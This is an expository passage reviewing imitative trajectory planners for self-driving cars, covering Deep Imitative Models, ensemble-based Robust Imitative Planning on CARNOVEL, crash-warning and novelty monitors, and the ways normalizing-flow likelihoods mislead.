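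Rhinehart and colleagues also offer goals that need no variance. The engineer draws a line segment or a polygon, and the planner picks the most likely plan under the prior among those that end on the segment or inside the polygon. In their illustrations, the car keeps to its lane even when the polygon is wide. The engineer must still choose the shape of the region, and if a bad map puts the whole polygon in the oncoming lane, every permitted plan ends there.

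### Driving results in CARLA

The expert in these experiments was CARLA's autopilot. Rhinehart and colleagues recorded about 25 hours of its driving in one simulated town, among 100 other vehicles, and cut the recordings into 60,701 training scenes. They tested the planner in that town and in a second one, with 25 drives in each condition. A drive counted as a success if the car reached, without a collision, the point on the road network farthest from its start.

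Deep Imitative Models compares its method with two baselines that used the same laser map and route planner. One was an imitation policy trained on the same trajectories to predict a single target point for the controller. The other used model-based reinforcement learning. It learned the car's physics from the recordings and searched for a path around the obstacles in the laser map, assuming other vehicles would keep a constant velocity. The results with traffic on the roads were as follows.

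| Planner | Success, training town | Success, new town | Ran red light, new town | Wrong lane, new town | Off road, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation baseline | 17% | 36% | 0% | 1.11% | 11.70% |
| Model-based baseline | 64% | 48% | 54% | 20.6% | 13.3% |
| Deep Imitative Models | 92% | 100% | 12% | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| Deep Imitative Models, waypoints adjusted to the lights | 100% | 92% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.15% |

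The gap to the baselines is too large to be due to chance. The last two rows differ by only two drives, which is weak evidence about which version is safer. Even a version with no failures in 25 drives could have a true failure rate of up to about 11%.

The simulator supplied the state of each traffic light, so no version had to recognise one. In the last row, a hand-written rule used that state to choose the waypoints. On red, it removed waypoints more than 5 metres away, so that the goal did not favour driving far. On green, it removed the near ones. Changing the goal, with no change to the prior, thus cut red-light violations from 12% to 0%, a small example of the control that a separate goal term gives an engineer.

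The baselines had weaknesses besides lacking a prior. The imitation policy drove well on straight roads, but at corners it had to work out a safe path implicitly because it output only one target point. The model-based planner could not detect lanes in the laser data, so it sometimes wandered into oncoming traffic. A baseline that predicted a full trajectory without a density would show how much the density itself contributes, but neither baseline does this. The earlier conditional imitation policy, which takes a turn command, succeeded on 38% of drives in the new town with traffic, but it received different route instructions, so its result is even less comparable.

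A more recent paper, *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (2026), better isolates the contribution of a prior. It tests a planner in MetaDrive, another driving simulator. The planner searches over action sequences, with 256 candidates and 12 rounds of refinement. Adding a learned prior over the actions raised the success rate from 88.80% to 99.33%, with the trajectory cost, action limits and search budget held fixed. The prior both helped set the search's starting point and added a term to the score, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Reaching the goal meant getting within 5 metres of it, and some runs began inside that radius. The result supports using a prior to find good plans, but it is weaker evidence that a prior prevents crashes.

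### Misplaced waypoints and potholes

Rhinehart and colleagues also tested the planner with waypoints placed on the wrong side of the road, in ten drives per town. The car still completed all ten drives in the training town and seven of ten in the new one. It spent only 0.34% of the time in the wrong lane in the training town and 3.16% in the new one, so the prior outweighed the waypoints.

But they had first increased the goal variance, tuning it in the simulator until the prior was strong enough to do this. In the worked example, they moved from the second row to the first because they knew that the waypoints were wrong. The planner could not detect this. A large variance can also cause errors when the directions are right but the situation is unusual. For example, if roadworks send traffic down the opposite lane, the prior would pull the car back towards its usual side.

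Deep Imitative Models also tested the planner with half of the waypoints accurate and the other half shifted at random, with a standard deviation of 8 metres. Success fell from 100% with accurate waypoints to 70% in the training town and 50% in the new one. Some of the shifted waypoints landed on a different road at a junction. A plan towards one of these is still good driving, but in the wrong direction, so the prior gives no reason to reject it.

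The pothole experiment tests whether an engineer can add a rule after training. The autopilot had never encountered a pothole. Rhinehart and colleagues placed simulated ones in the lane, mostly on its right-hand side and about 15 metres before each waypoint, and gave the planner a map of them. Each planned position near a pothole lowered the plan's score. The car steered around most of the potholes without retraining.

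| | Potholes hit, without the cost | Potholes hit, with the cost | Success, without the cost | Success, with the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town | 177 of 230 | 10 of 230 | 100% | 90% |
| New town | 82 of 154 | 35 of 154 | 100% | 70% |

This is the best evidence in the paper that a trajectory prior makes a planner easier to constrain. A policy that outputs only throttle and steering can't use such a map without retraining. However, the planner can use the map because it searches over trajectories and scores them, so the model-based baseline could in principle use it too. The prior adds a preference for swerves that otherwise resemble the expert's driving.

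Avoiding the potholes also made the car drive closer to the centreline and sometimes enter the opposite lane, where it spent 1.53% of its time in both towns. Success fell by one drive in ten in the training town and by three in ten in the new one. With so few drives, the size of the fall is very uncertain, but avoiding a pothole isn't worthwhile if it leads to a collision. The penalty is also soft, so the planner can still choose a trajectory over a pothole if it scores well enough on the other terms, and the car still hit 23% of the potholes in the new town.

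### What the two scores explain

The log prior and the log goal likelihood determine the car's action, because the planner chooses the plan with the highest sum. If an engineer changes only the goal variance, the car may take the other plan, as in the worked example. The later part of the plan also affects the driving. The controller in the early version aimed at a point only 5 metres ahead, but all 40 positions count towards the score, so a position three seconds away can affect which plan the planner chooses and therefore how the car steers now. In PDM-Hybrid, by contrast, the learned correction to the later part of the plan had no effect on the driving.

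The scores are useful for the narrow task of explaining why the planner chose one plan over another. If the car enters the oncoming lane, the engineer can see that plan A scored 13 points lower than plan B on the prior but 32 points higher on the goal. The obvious things to check next are the waypoint and its variance.

The scores don't show why the prior gave plan A −25. The plan may have crossed the centreline or braked too hard, or it may have been a harmless manoeuvre that the autopilot never happened to make. The score is the same in each case, and the reason for it lies in neural networks that are no easier to interpret than those of an end-to-end policy.

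The flow's log prior is a sum over 40 steps, so an engineer can find the step at which a plan loses the most density. At each step, the two terms of the density formula also distinguish a movement far from the predicted position from a vague prediction. Doubling the spread in both directions at every step would lower the log prior of a plan that exactly follows the predicted positions by about 55, so the same value can mean an odd plan in a clear scene or an ordinary plan in an ambiguous one. This breakdown shows where and how the density is low, but not why. Some later planners produce written reasons along with the trajectory, though those reasons may not match the computation.

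In *Imitative Planning using Conditional Normalizing Flow*, Agarwal, Gulino and colleagues (2020) change what the density represents. They point out that plans from imitation learning typically need a separate, inspectable cost calculation before anyone can trust them on the road. Their system, FlowPlan, trains a flow to match that calculation directly. A trajectory has a high density when its cost is low, and the cost is a sum of readable terms for things such as collisions, lane boundaries and the car's dynamics, with a reward for distance travelled. An engineer can then trace a low density to a named penalty, to the extent that the flow has learned the costs accurately. However, people have to write the costs by hand, which learning from drivers was supposed to avoid. They tested FlowPlan on recorded scenes by measuring the cost of its samples, so the results don't show how a car would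 drive with it.

Rhinehart and colleagues also tested whether the score could identify unreliable plans, using 1,650 recorded scenes held out of training. They set a threshold using plans to places where the expert had gone, and flagged any plan that scored below it as unreliable. The planner then planned a path either to the expert's real end point or to a waypoint 2.5 metres off the road. This flagged 97.5% of the plans to off-road waypoints, and 90.2% of all flagged plans were to off-road waypoints.

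The second figure depends on having equal numbers of good and bad waypoints. The threshold also rejected 10.6% of the plans to the expert's own end points, so if only one waypoint in a hundred were bad, about 11 in 12 rejections would be false alarms. With ordinary route waypoints 20 metres ahead, it rejected 26.2% of plans.

The test also shows only that the score drops when the goal is off the road. It doesn't show that low scores come before collisions, or that a high score can be trusted in a place unlike the training town, where the density is an extrapolation. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), including Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine, concede in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* that a planner relying on a single model of this kind doesn't account for its lack of relevant data and is prone to fail in unfamiliar scenes.

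## Detecting unfamiliar roads: Robust Imitative Planning and CARNOVEL

Filos and colleagues also measured how poorly a single prior performs in unfamiliar scenes, and proposed a remedy. They trained planners on recordings of the simulator's autopilot in one CARLA town and tested them on kinds of road that the town lacks. Their benchmark, CARNOVEL, includes seven routes with turns at unusual angles, four with hills and five with roundabouts. Each planner drove each route ten times, from a different random starting state each time. A drive counted as a success only if the car reached its destination without an infraction.

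### A single prior on new roads

The plain policy in the comparison was CIL, the conditional imitation policy that takes a turn command. Both CIL and Deep Imitative Models used laser data, so a difference in sensors can't explain the results. Deep Imitative Models succeeded on 74% of the drives with unusual turns, compared with 66% for CIL, and on 70% of those with hills, compared with 60%. Both succeeded on 20% of the drives with roundabouts. Over all 160 drives, Deep Imitative Models succeeded on 90 and CIL on 80, a gap that chance could easily produce.

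Deep Imitative Models also committed more infractions per kilometre than CIL on two of the three kinds of road, with 6.9 against 4.7 on hills and 6.2 against 4.6 at roundabouts. (The paper's appendix gives 3.6 for CIL at roundabouts, which would widen the gap.) They committed fewer on unusual turns, 5.6 against 7.0. An explicit density therefore gave little protection on roads with unfamiliar shapes.

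The paper gives the success rate of Deep Imitative Models at roundabouts as "almost 0%" in the text but 20%, or ten drives out of 50, in the results table. Both are far below the method's near-perfect results in CARLA's second town.

The prior did help on the fourth group, the 11 BusyTown routes, where Deep Imitative Models succeeded on 47% of drives and CIL on 5%. But a policy that had no density and read the simulator's true state succeeded on 65% there. The same policy succeeded on only 3% of drives on unusual turns, 5% on hills and 0% at roundabouts, so exact knowledge of the scene did not make up for a lack of training on similar roads.

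### Training several priors

A prior's two peaks at a left turn, one for waiting and one for going, would remain even if engineers added more recordings, because both choices are reasonable. Filos and colleagues distinguish this kind of uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little relevant training data and shrinks as engineers add more. A single prior does not measure epistemic uncertainty. It assigns a density to every trajectory around a roundabout even if no recording includes a roundabout.

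Their method, Robust Imitative Planning (RIP), trains an ensemble of priors. All have the same architecture, but each starts from different random weights and learns from its own random resample of the recordings. Where the recordings are plentiful, training pushes the priors towards similar densities. On an unfamiliar road, the training data constrain them much less, so they may extrapolate in different directions. With K priors, the disagreement about a plan s in a scene φ is the variance of its log-likelihoods:

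u(s) = (1/K) Σₖ [log qₖ(s | φ) − m(s)]²,

where qₖ is the density from prior k and m(s) is the mean of the K log-likelihoods. A change of units shifts all K log-likelihoods by the same amount, so it leaves their variance unchanged.

Measuring disagreement doesn't tell the car where to go, so RIP also changes the planning rule. It keeps the goal term of Deep Imitative Models but replaces the single log prior with a combination of all K. The worst-case rule uses the lowest of them:

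best plan = the s that maximises minₖ log qₖ(s | φ) + log p(G | s, φ).

The average rule replaces the minimum with m(s). A very low density from any one prior can rule out a plan under the worst-case rule, while under the average rule it still counts heavily but can be outweighed by high values from the other priors.

### Three models and three trajectories

Filos and colleagues illustrate the idea with an unfamiliar scene in which trajectories 1 and 2 end in a crash and trajectory 3 is safe. Three models score the trajectories as follows. The last row, which is not in their example, applies the variance formula to the scores.

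| | Trajectory 1 (crash) | Trajectory 2 (crash) | Trajectory 3 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Model 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Worst case | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average (geometric mean) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Variance of the logs | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

A planner that relied only on model 1 would choose trajectory 1, one that relied only on model 2 would choose trajectory 2, and both would crash. The worst-case rule compares each trajectory's lowest value (0.2, 0.1 and 0.3) and picks trajectory 3. The average rule also picks trajectory 3. Averaging logarithms amounts to taking a geometric mean, which for trajectory 3 is the cube root of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.38. The models also disagree least about trajectory 3, the safe one.

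The models' scores don't measure whether a trajectory crashes. The rules work here because models 1 and 2 make different mistakes, and each gives a lower score to the trajectory the other scores highest. If model 2 had instead scored the trajectories 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the worst-case scores would be 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the planner would choose trajectory 1 and crash. The average rule would make the same choice. If all the models shared a mistake, they would agree on a bad plan, and the variance would also be low. Priors trained on the same recordings can easily share a mistake. In CARLA's construction scenes, for example, every resample of the recordings would still contain the cones next to the blocked lane.

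### Driving results

The table adds the ensemble's results to the results of the two planners that don't use an ensemble. The best-case rule, which Filos and colleagues included as a baseline, scores each plan by its most favourable prior.

| Planner | Turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Successes in 160 drives | Infractions per km (turns, hills, roundabouts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIL | 66% | 60% | 20% | 80 | 7.0, 4.7, 4.6 |
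| Deep Imitative Models | 74% | 70% | 20% | 90 | 5.6, 6.9, 6.2 |
| RIP, best case | 69% | 75% | 6% | 81 | 7.9, 5.5, 6.8 |
| RIP, average | 84% | 97.5% | 38% | 117 | 7.9, 0.3, 5.5 |
| RIP, worst case | 87% | 87.5% | 42% | 117 | 4.9, 1.8, 4.3 |

The worst-case rule did best on turns, with 87% success, and at roundabouts, with 42%, while the average rule did best on hills, with 97.5%. Each rule succeeded on 117 drives in total. The worst-case rule had fewer infractions than the single prior on every kind of road, but the average rule had more than the single prior on unusual turns.

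The best-case row is the most informative control because that planner also had several priors but did no better overall than CIL. The gain therefore comes from penalising plans to which some of the priors assign low probability, not simply from having more networks. Filos and colleagues also published a short code example with a reversed sign, so its "worst case" option actually optimises for the best case. Anyone who copied it would get the best-case rule, which succeeded on 6% of roundabout drives.

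The printed spreads are ±14.2 points for the 87%, ±7.9 for the 97.5% and ±6.3 for the 42%. Filos and colleagues label these as standard errors, but they match standard deviations over ten rounds of driving. For example, if the car completed all four hill routes in nine rounds and three of the four in the tenth, the mean would be 97.5% and the standard deviation 7.9 points. If the printed figures are standard deviations, the standard error of each mean would be about a third as large, and all three gains over Deep Imitative Models would be more than twice their standard error.

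The same arithmetic also shows how few roads the test covers. A mean of 42% with a spread of 6.3 means that the car completed two of the five roundabouts in nine rounds and three in the tenth. It most likely completed the same two nearly every time and failed at the others. Repeating a route ten times gives good evidence about that route but little about other roundabouts, and the rise from 20% to 42% may reflect one more roundabout that the planner could drive.

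Filos and colleagues also compared forecasts with real driving in nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. The worst-case rule reduced the average error in the final position from 8.2 to 7.5 metres in Boston and from 8.9 to 8.1 metres in Singapore. The test was open-loop, and they could not control how much the test scenes differed from the training data, so the results are weak evidence about driving on unfamiliar roads.

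RIP has to evaluate every prior at each step of its search. To save time, Filos and colleagues tried choosing from a fixed library of 64 trajectories, made by clustering the expert's plans. This was 20 times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones. A library drawn from one town's roads may contain no trajectory that fits a roundabout, which would leave the ensemble without a good plan to choose.

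### The crash-warning test

RIP can drive better without its uncertainty giving a useful warning of a crash, so Filos and colleagues tested the warning separately. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and measured the method's uncertainty 4 seconds before impact. For Deep Imitative Models, they used the negative log-likelihood of the plan, which should be high when the plan is unlike the expert's driving. This gave no useful warning, because a single prior can assign a high likelihood to a plan that ends in a crash. For RIP, they used the variance across the ensemble, which did give a useful warning.

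This is good evidence that disagreement carries information that a single likelihood lacks, but much weaker evidence that it works as an alarm. The only results are a plot of accuracy against the alarm threshold, with no false alarm rate for ordinary driving. Each method was also tested on scenes from its own crashes, so the two detectors were not compared on the same events.

In a harder test on real roads, the ensemble detected unfamiliar scenes barely better than guessing. *Shifts* (2021) introduced a dataset of 600,000 scenes recorded by the self-driving fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) used it to compare ways of detecting scenes that came from cities absent from the training data (Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv) or had rain, sleet or snow. The measure was the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar scene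 a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. An ensemble of five Deep Imitative Models achieved 50.9%, and a single one achieved 51.8%.

The models in this test predict the movements of other vehicles rather than plan for the ego vehicle. A quiet street in Tel Aviv may also be easy for a model trained in Moscow, in which case agreement among the priors would be appropriate. The result therefore doesn't refute the crash-warning test, but it is evidence against using disagreement as a general way to detect new places.

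De Vita and colleagues reached 71.0% with a different signal. They trained an extra network to forecast the second half of a vehicle's past movement from the first half. Since the second half is already known, they could check the forecast and measure how strongly its error would change the network's internal values. The size of the error itself scored only 51.0%. On another dataset, unfamiliar manoeuvres often produced a weaker signal than familiar ones, so engineers can't assume a strong signal always means danger.

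Ensembles can still be a good choice in other settings, despite the poor result on *Shifts*. *probly* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods that is not specific to driving, found ensembles of deep networks consistently among the best across its tasks.

### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

Disagreement can also be low because all the models are missing the same information. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) uses an ensemble to predict what a car will observe next, and warns that a vehicle hidden from view may cause no disagreement if the visible part of the scene is simple. In the left turn, if a van hid a motorcycle, every model would receive the same view of a seemingly empty gap and could confidently recommend going.

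*ExecDiffuser* (2026) gives a rough measure of this problem in another planner that accounts for forecast uncertainty. The planner detected 87.6% of the events that required an emergency fallback manoeuvre. Its rate of wrongly accepting plans as valid was 2.70% overall but 5.14% at intersections with blocked views.

A planner's choices can also make its own ensemble less reliable. *Better Calibrated, Better Planned* (2026) studied simulated survey boats that map an oil spill and use a model's uncertainty to decide where to go next. In the training data, typically 22% of the observed points lay on the spill, but boats guided by deep learning models took 49% to 82% of their observations there. As the observations accumulated, the ensemble's error grew even at points the boats had already measured, while its estimated uncertainty fell. The analogy to driving is loose because cars don't choose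 routes to collect data, but an ensemble that looks reliable on recordings may also become unreliable in closed-loop driving.

### Warnings from end-to-end policies

A system can warn of a crash without a trajectory prior. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor on three end-to-end policies' internal representations of other vehicles, the ego vehicle and the map, without changing the policies. The monitor learned from recorded failures to predict a collision, a serious traffic violation or a departure from the route within 2 seconds. Given a moment before a failure and an ordinary moment, it scored the moment before the failure higher 83% to 87% of the time.

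With false alarms on no more than 5% of ordinary frames, the monitor detected between 50% and 73% of the failures. Warnings came an average of 0.7 to 1.2 seconds before a failure, counting missed failures as zero. A 5% false-alarm rate would mean about three minutes of false alarms in every hour of uneventful driving. Liang and colleagues chose these thresholds using the test routes. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, a simpler check of how much recent plans had changed detected 60% of one policy's failures, compared with 44% for the monitor.

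*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise estimates collision risk from the intermediate outputs of four end-to-end planners. Its simpler monitor was not significantly more precise than a hand-written check of the planner's predictions. A version that also used the predicted positions of nearby vehicles did better.

The main advantage of an ensemble is that its priors can be trained without examples of crashes, whereas the monitor in *SRP* was trained on failures of the policy it checks. However, an ensemble requires training and running several networks instead of one, which *Mimir* (2025) cites as an objection to the method of Filos and colleagues.

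### Asking for help

When the ensemble disagrees too much, the car can prompt a human to take over. Filos and colleagues call this version AdaRIP, for adaptive robust imitative planning. At each step, the planner finds its best plan and computes its variance u. If u exceeds a threshold, the expert supplies a trajectory instead, and the system adds it to the training data and updates the priors. Engineers set the threshold on separate validation data, according to how many missed warnings they will accept. Unlike DAgger, AdaRIP requests the expert's corrections only when the priors disagree.

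Filos and colleagues tested AdaRIP on the CARNOVEL routes where RIP did worst, with up to three demonstrations per route, and success rose with more demonstrations. CARLA's autopilot stood in for the human driver, but it is always attentive and needs no time to understand the scene. They acknowledge that the method needs many demonstrations and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. A car that learned a roundabout this way might become worse at ordinary junctions, a problem they did not address. The car also cannot ask for help with a mistake that all the priors share.

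A correct request for help is useless if it comes too late. In the CARLA experiments of *RoG-DAgger* (2026), an automated expert took over when a collision threatened. Delaying the takeover by 0.3 seconds raised the rate of collisions with the threatening road user from 11.1% to 28.0%, while taking over earlier than the default had no clear benefit. A distracted person would probably need far longer than 0.3 seconds to take over, so a warning 4 seconds ahead might be enough, but a warning 1 second ahead probably would not. *Shifts* suggests extra caution or a call to a remote operator, who would also need time to understand the scene.

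The car can respond to uncertainty without a human, but so far the results are mixed. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) draws many trajectories from a diffusion planner and treats their spread as uncertainty. A simple rule based on that spread raised the driving score in CARLA by 1.7%. But the spread of samples from one model mostly reflects the variety in the recorded driving, and may not reveal when the model lacks relevant data.

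The uncertainty monitor in *AutoAgent0* lowered success on altered routes by slowing the car. It also lowered success on familiar routes, from 75.0% to 60.0%. The monitor used the scores of only one model, so its failure is weak evidence about ensembles. The full system can look for another manoeuvre as well as brake. In the same test, it succeeded on 85.0% of the altered routes, compared with 52.5% for the planner alone.

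## When a trajectory's likelihood misleads

The likelihood from a single prior failed the crash-warning test, and researchers had already found a related failure in image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained normalizing flows, the type of model behind Deep Imitative Models, on one set of images and then computed the likelihood of images from another.

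### House numbers and everyday objects

A flow trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to its training photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues measured this in bits per dimension, the negative log likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more likely image. House numbers averaged 2.389 and new CIFAR-10 photographs 3.464. With 3,072 values per image, the gap is about 3,300 bits, or a density ratio of roughly 10^994. A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, and two other types of generative model had the same problem. But a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs.

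Part of the explanation is that the house-number images have about the same average pixel values as the others but vary less. If a model has correctly learned a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its training data have an average log density of −1.42. Unfamiliar data with the same mean and half the standard deviation average −1.04, because they sit closer to the middle of the curve, where the density is highest. Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate version of this result for a restricted kind of flow, and raised the likelihood of images by making them greyer. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows changed almost nothing.

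In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined how a flow's layers predict some pixels from others. A pixel's colour can be predicted well from its neighbours in almost any photograph, so the flow learns mostly what images have in common and little about what they depict. They also prove that for any bounded density there is another with the same values on every training image and arbitrarily high values on any finite set of other images. The two densities have the same training loss, so which images outside the training set get a high likelihood depends largely on the network's architecture.

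Flows detected unfamiliar images better when Kirichenko and colleagues trained them on features from an image-classifying network instead of raw pixels. A flow trained on features of faces distinguished faces from house numbers almost perfectly. A flow trained on features of everyday objects ranked 73% of random pairs of objects and house numbers correctly. The *Shifts* comparison uses the same measure.

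The failure is much rarer in tables than in images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets, where its likelihood was the best of 14 detectors, with an average ranking accuracy of 86%. They attribute this to tables having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations than images. A plan of 40 positions has 80 numbers, about as many as a large table in that collection has columns, but each position depends strongly on the one before, much as neighbouring pixels depend on each other. Their definition of failure also requires most rival detectors to do clearly better, so it leaves out datasets on which every detector does badly, whereas a car needs a detector that works in absolute terms.

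A more accurate density can be worse at detecting unfamiliar data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example with familiar data centred on 0 and unfamiliar data centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under the exact model of the familiar data, the familiar point has the higher likelihood in 86% of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar point. A model wrongly centred far to the left fits the familiar data very poorly but ranks 92% of pairs correctly, because its likelihood falls steadily from left to right across the data. In *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025), partly trained flows mostly detected unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones. Engineers therefore can't assume that improving a prior's fit to recorded driving will improve its warnings.

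### A likely plan in an unfamiliar scene

These image models estimate the density of the image itself. A planner's prior estimates the density of a trajectory s given a scene φ, which is only part of what one would need to recognise an unfamiliar situation:

log p(s, φ) = log p(φ) + log q(s | φ).

The prior supplies the last term. In every scene, familiar or not, it spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible trajectories, so some of them must be likely. p(φ) measures how often scenes like φ appeared in training, and the prior doesn't include it.

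Suppose a car trained only on dry streets comes to a straight street under a metre of water. The network may respond to the straight kerbs and predict a straight drive very confidently. In the flow from Deep Imitative Models, narrowing the spread at every step from 5 centimetres to 2 raises the log density of the best plan by 73. The plan to drive into the water would then score higher than an ordinary plan on a dry street. Even a prior that perfectly matched the drivers in every recorded scene could score the plans this way.

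Detecting the flood requires judging the scene. One could train a second model to estimate p(φ), but the image results would apply to it directly, because an overhead laser map is an image. A nearly blank map from a failing sensor might score as very familiar, just as flat-coloured images did.

Using learned features in place of the raw map has helped less in driving than it did with photographs. De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from a forecaster's training data, then tried to detect them. A density model of the forecaster's internal features had a ranking accuracy of 55% to 71%. Another such model reached 56.8% on the new cities and weather in *Shifts*. The features a forecaster learns for predicting motion may leave out much of what makes a place unfamiliar.

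*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) offers a remedy for images that also relies on a separate judgement of familiarity. It compares each input with a stored set of training images and perturbs it more strongly the less it resembles them. This restores the expected order of likelihoods, even when the flow receives only meaningless noise in place of the image. Detection therefore seems to depend mostly on the comparison with stored images.

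### The most likely plan is not a typical one

Likelihood can also mislead in familiar scenes. In Deep Imitative Models, each plan has 80 noise values, and their squared distance from the centre (all zeros) averages 80. Samples therefore lie about 8.9 from the centre, with 95% between about 7.5 and 10.3. The log density falls by half the squared distance, so the centre is on average 40 nats (natural-log units) more likely than a sample, a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷.

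Samples still almost never land near the centre, because that region has so little volume. In 80 dimensions, halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴. The region that holds nearly all the samples, called the typical set, is a thin shell here.

If the spread at each step is the same for every plan, the centre is also the most likely trajectory. On this trajectory, the car follows the predicted position exactly at all 40 steps, with none of the small variations of human driving. The trajectory is therefore unlike any sample, though it may still give a good ride.

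A likelihood check can accept a dangerous plan. Suppose a plan follows the prediction exactly except for one sideways jump of five standard deviations. The jump lowers the plan's log-likelihood by 12.5 nats, but that still leaves it 27.5 nats above an average sample's. If the standard deviation is 5 centimetres, the jump moves the car 25 centimetres sideways in a tenth of a second, or 2.5 metres per second. Unless later steps corrected it, the car would leave its lane in under a second. A threshold low enough to accept ordinary human driving would accept this plan too. Rhinehart and colleagues partly avoided the problem by setting their threshold with optimised plans instead of recorded drives.

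A typicality test flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. It would catch the sideways jump, which is only 5 from the centre. But it would also flag the perfectly smooth plan and probably most others that a planner finds by maximising likelihood, so it is better suited to planners that sample than to planners that search. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the test also misses unfamiliar inputs whose likelihoods are ordinary, and that it requires a batch of inputs that are either all familiar or all unfamiliar. Successive moments on one road nearly meet that requirement, but a car may not have time to collect many of them.

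### The ranking depends on the coordinates

Changing coordinates can reverse the ranking of plans, although changing units cannot. Suppose a prior describes how fast a car crosses a junction 20 metres wide. Its density is 0.3 per metre per second at a speed of 4 metres per second and 0.1 at 10, so the slow crossing is three times as likely. An engineer could instead describe the same crossings by their duration, t = 20/v. This multiplies the density by v²/20, giving 0.24 per second for the slow crossing and 0.5 for the fast one, so the fast crossing is now about twice as likely.

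The drivers behave the same way in both descriptions, and the probability of crossing at between 3 and 5 metres per second is the same. But the density peaks at a different speed, so a planner that maximises density might cross at that speed instead. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Le Lan and Dinh that detection by likelihood can fail for this reason even with a perfect model.

A likelihood ratio removes this dependence. It divides an input's density under one model by its density under another, and the conversion factor cancels. For images, the second model can estimate how likely the background is, so that large plain areas no longer dominate the score. For a planner, the second model could predict trajectories without seeing the scene. The ratio would then be high for a smooth, straight plan only if the street made that plan more likely than usual. On the flooded street, however,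 the kerbs would still make driving straight on more likely, so the ratio could stay high. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that this and several related corrections rely on one or a few numbers computed from a model's overall likelihood.

### What a search for high likelihood finds

Maximising a learned density is riskier than sampling from it. Suppose training has left a false peak, a tiny region of bad trajectories with a very high density but only a millionth of the total probability. A planner that draws one sample per plan would pick a trajectory from this region about once in a million plans. Gradient ascent might end there every time it started nearby, because it moves towards higher density regardless of the region's total probability. The flat-coloured images, a mild example, are the most likely inputs tested but look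 like nothing in the training set, so a search for the most likely image could well end at something similar. A goal term, a good starting point or an ensemble's worst-case rule can keep the search away from some false peaks.

A true peak can also be a bad plan, because a prior learns what drivers did, including their faults. If most recorded drivers roll slowly through a stop sign, a plan that does so has a high likelihood, and no likelihood check will object to it. Choosing the most likely plan can even make the fault more common. If 70% of drivers roll through and 30% stop, and the two peaks are equally narrow, the planner rolls through every time. (If only 30% rolled through, it would always stop, so the same rule can suppress a minority's faults.)

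nuPlan's closed-loop score gives a rough idea of how far recorded driving is from perfect. On one standard set of scenarios, a replay of the human drivers' own trajectories scores 93.53, not 100. Some of the missing points may come from the simulation or from the way the benchmark applies its rules, so the gap is not a direct measure of human error. But it does mean that a planner could copy the recordings exactly and still lose points. PDM-Closed, which learned nothing from them, scored about the same in the tests by Dauner and colleagues.

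### Watching forecasts go wrong

A car can also look for novelty by checking its past forecasts against what then happened. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, do this for forecasts of other vehicles. Forecast errors switch between a low and a high level even in familiar traffic, rarely on highways and almost constantly among pedestrians, so a single large error is weak evidence. Their monitor groups successive errors into blocks and measures how far each block's pattern, D, is from the pattern in familiar traffic. It then updates a running total W:

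W ← max(0, W + D − ζ).

The allowance ζ absorbs ordinary variation. An isolated bad block raises the total only briefly, while a lasting change pushes it past the alarm threshold. The table compares this monitor with a score based on the forecaster's likelihood. The last two columns give the false-alarm rate on familiar cases when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

| Recordings | Ranking accuracy, likelihood | Ranking accuracy, error monitor | False alarms, likelihood | False alarms, error monitor |
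|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (highway) | 71% | 93% | 62% | 24% |
| nuScenes (mixed urban) | 64% | 89% | 71% | 31% |
| ApolloScape (unstructured urban) | 58% | 84% | 78% | 39% |

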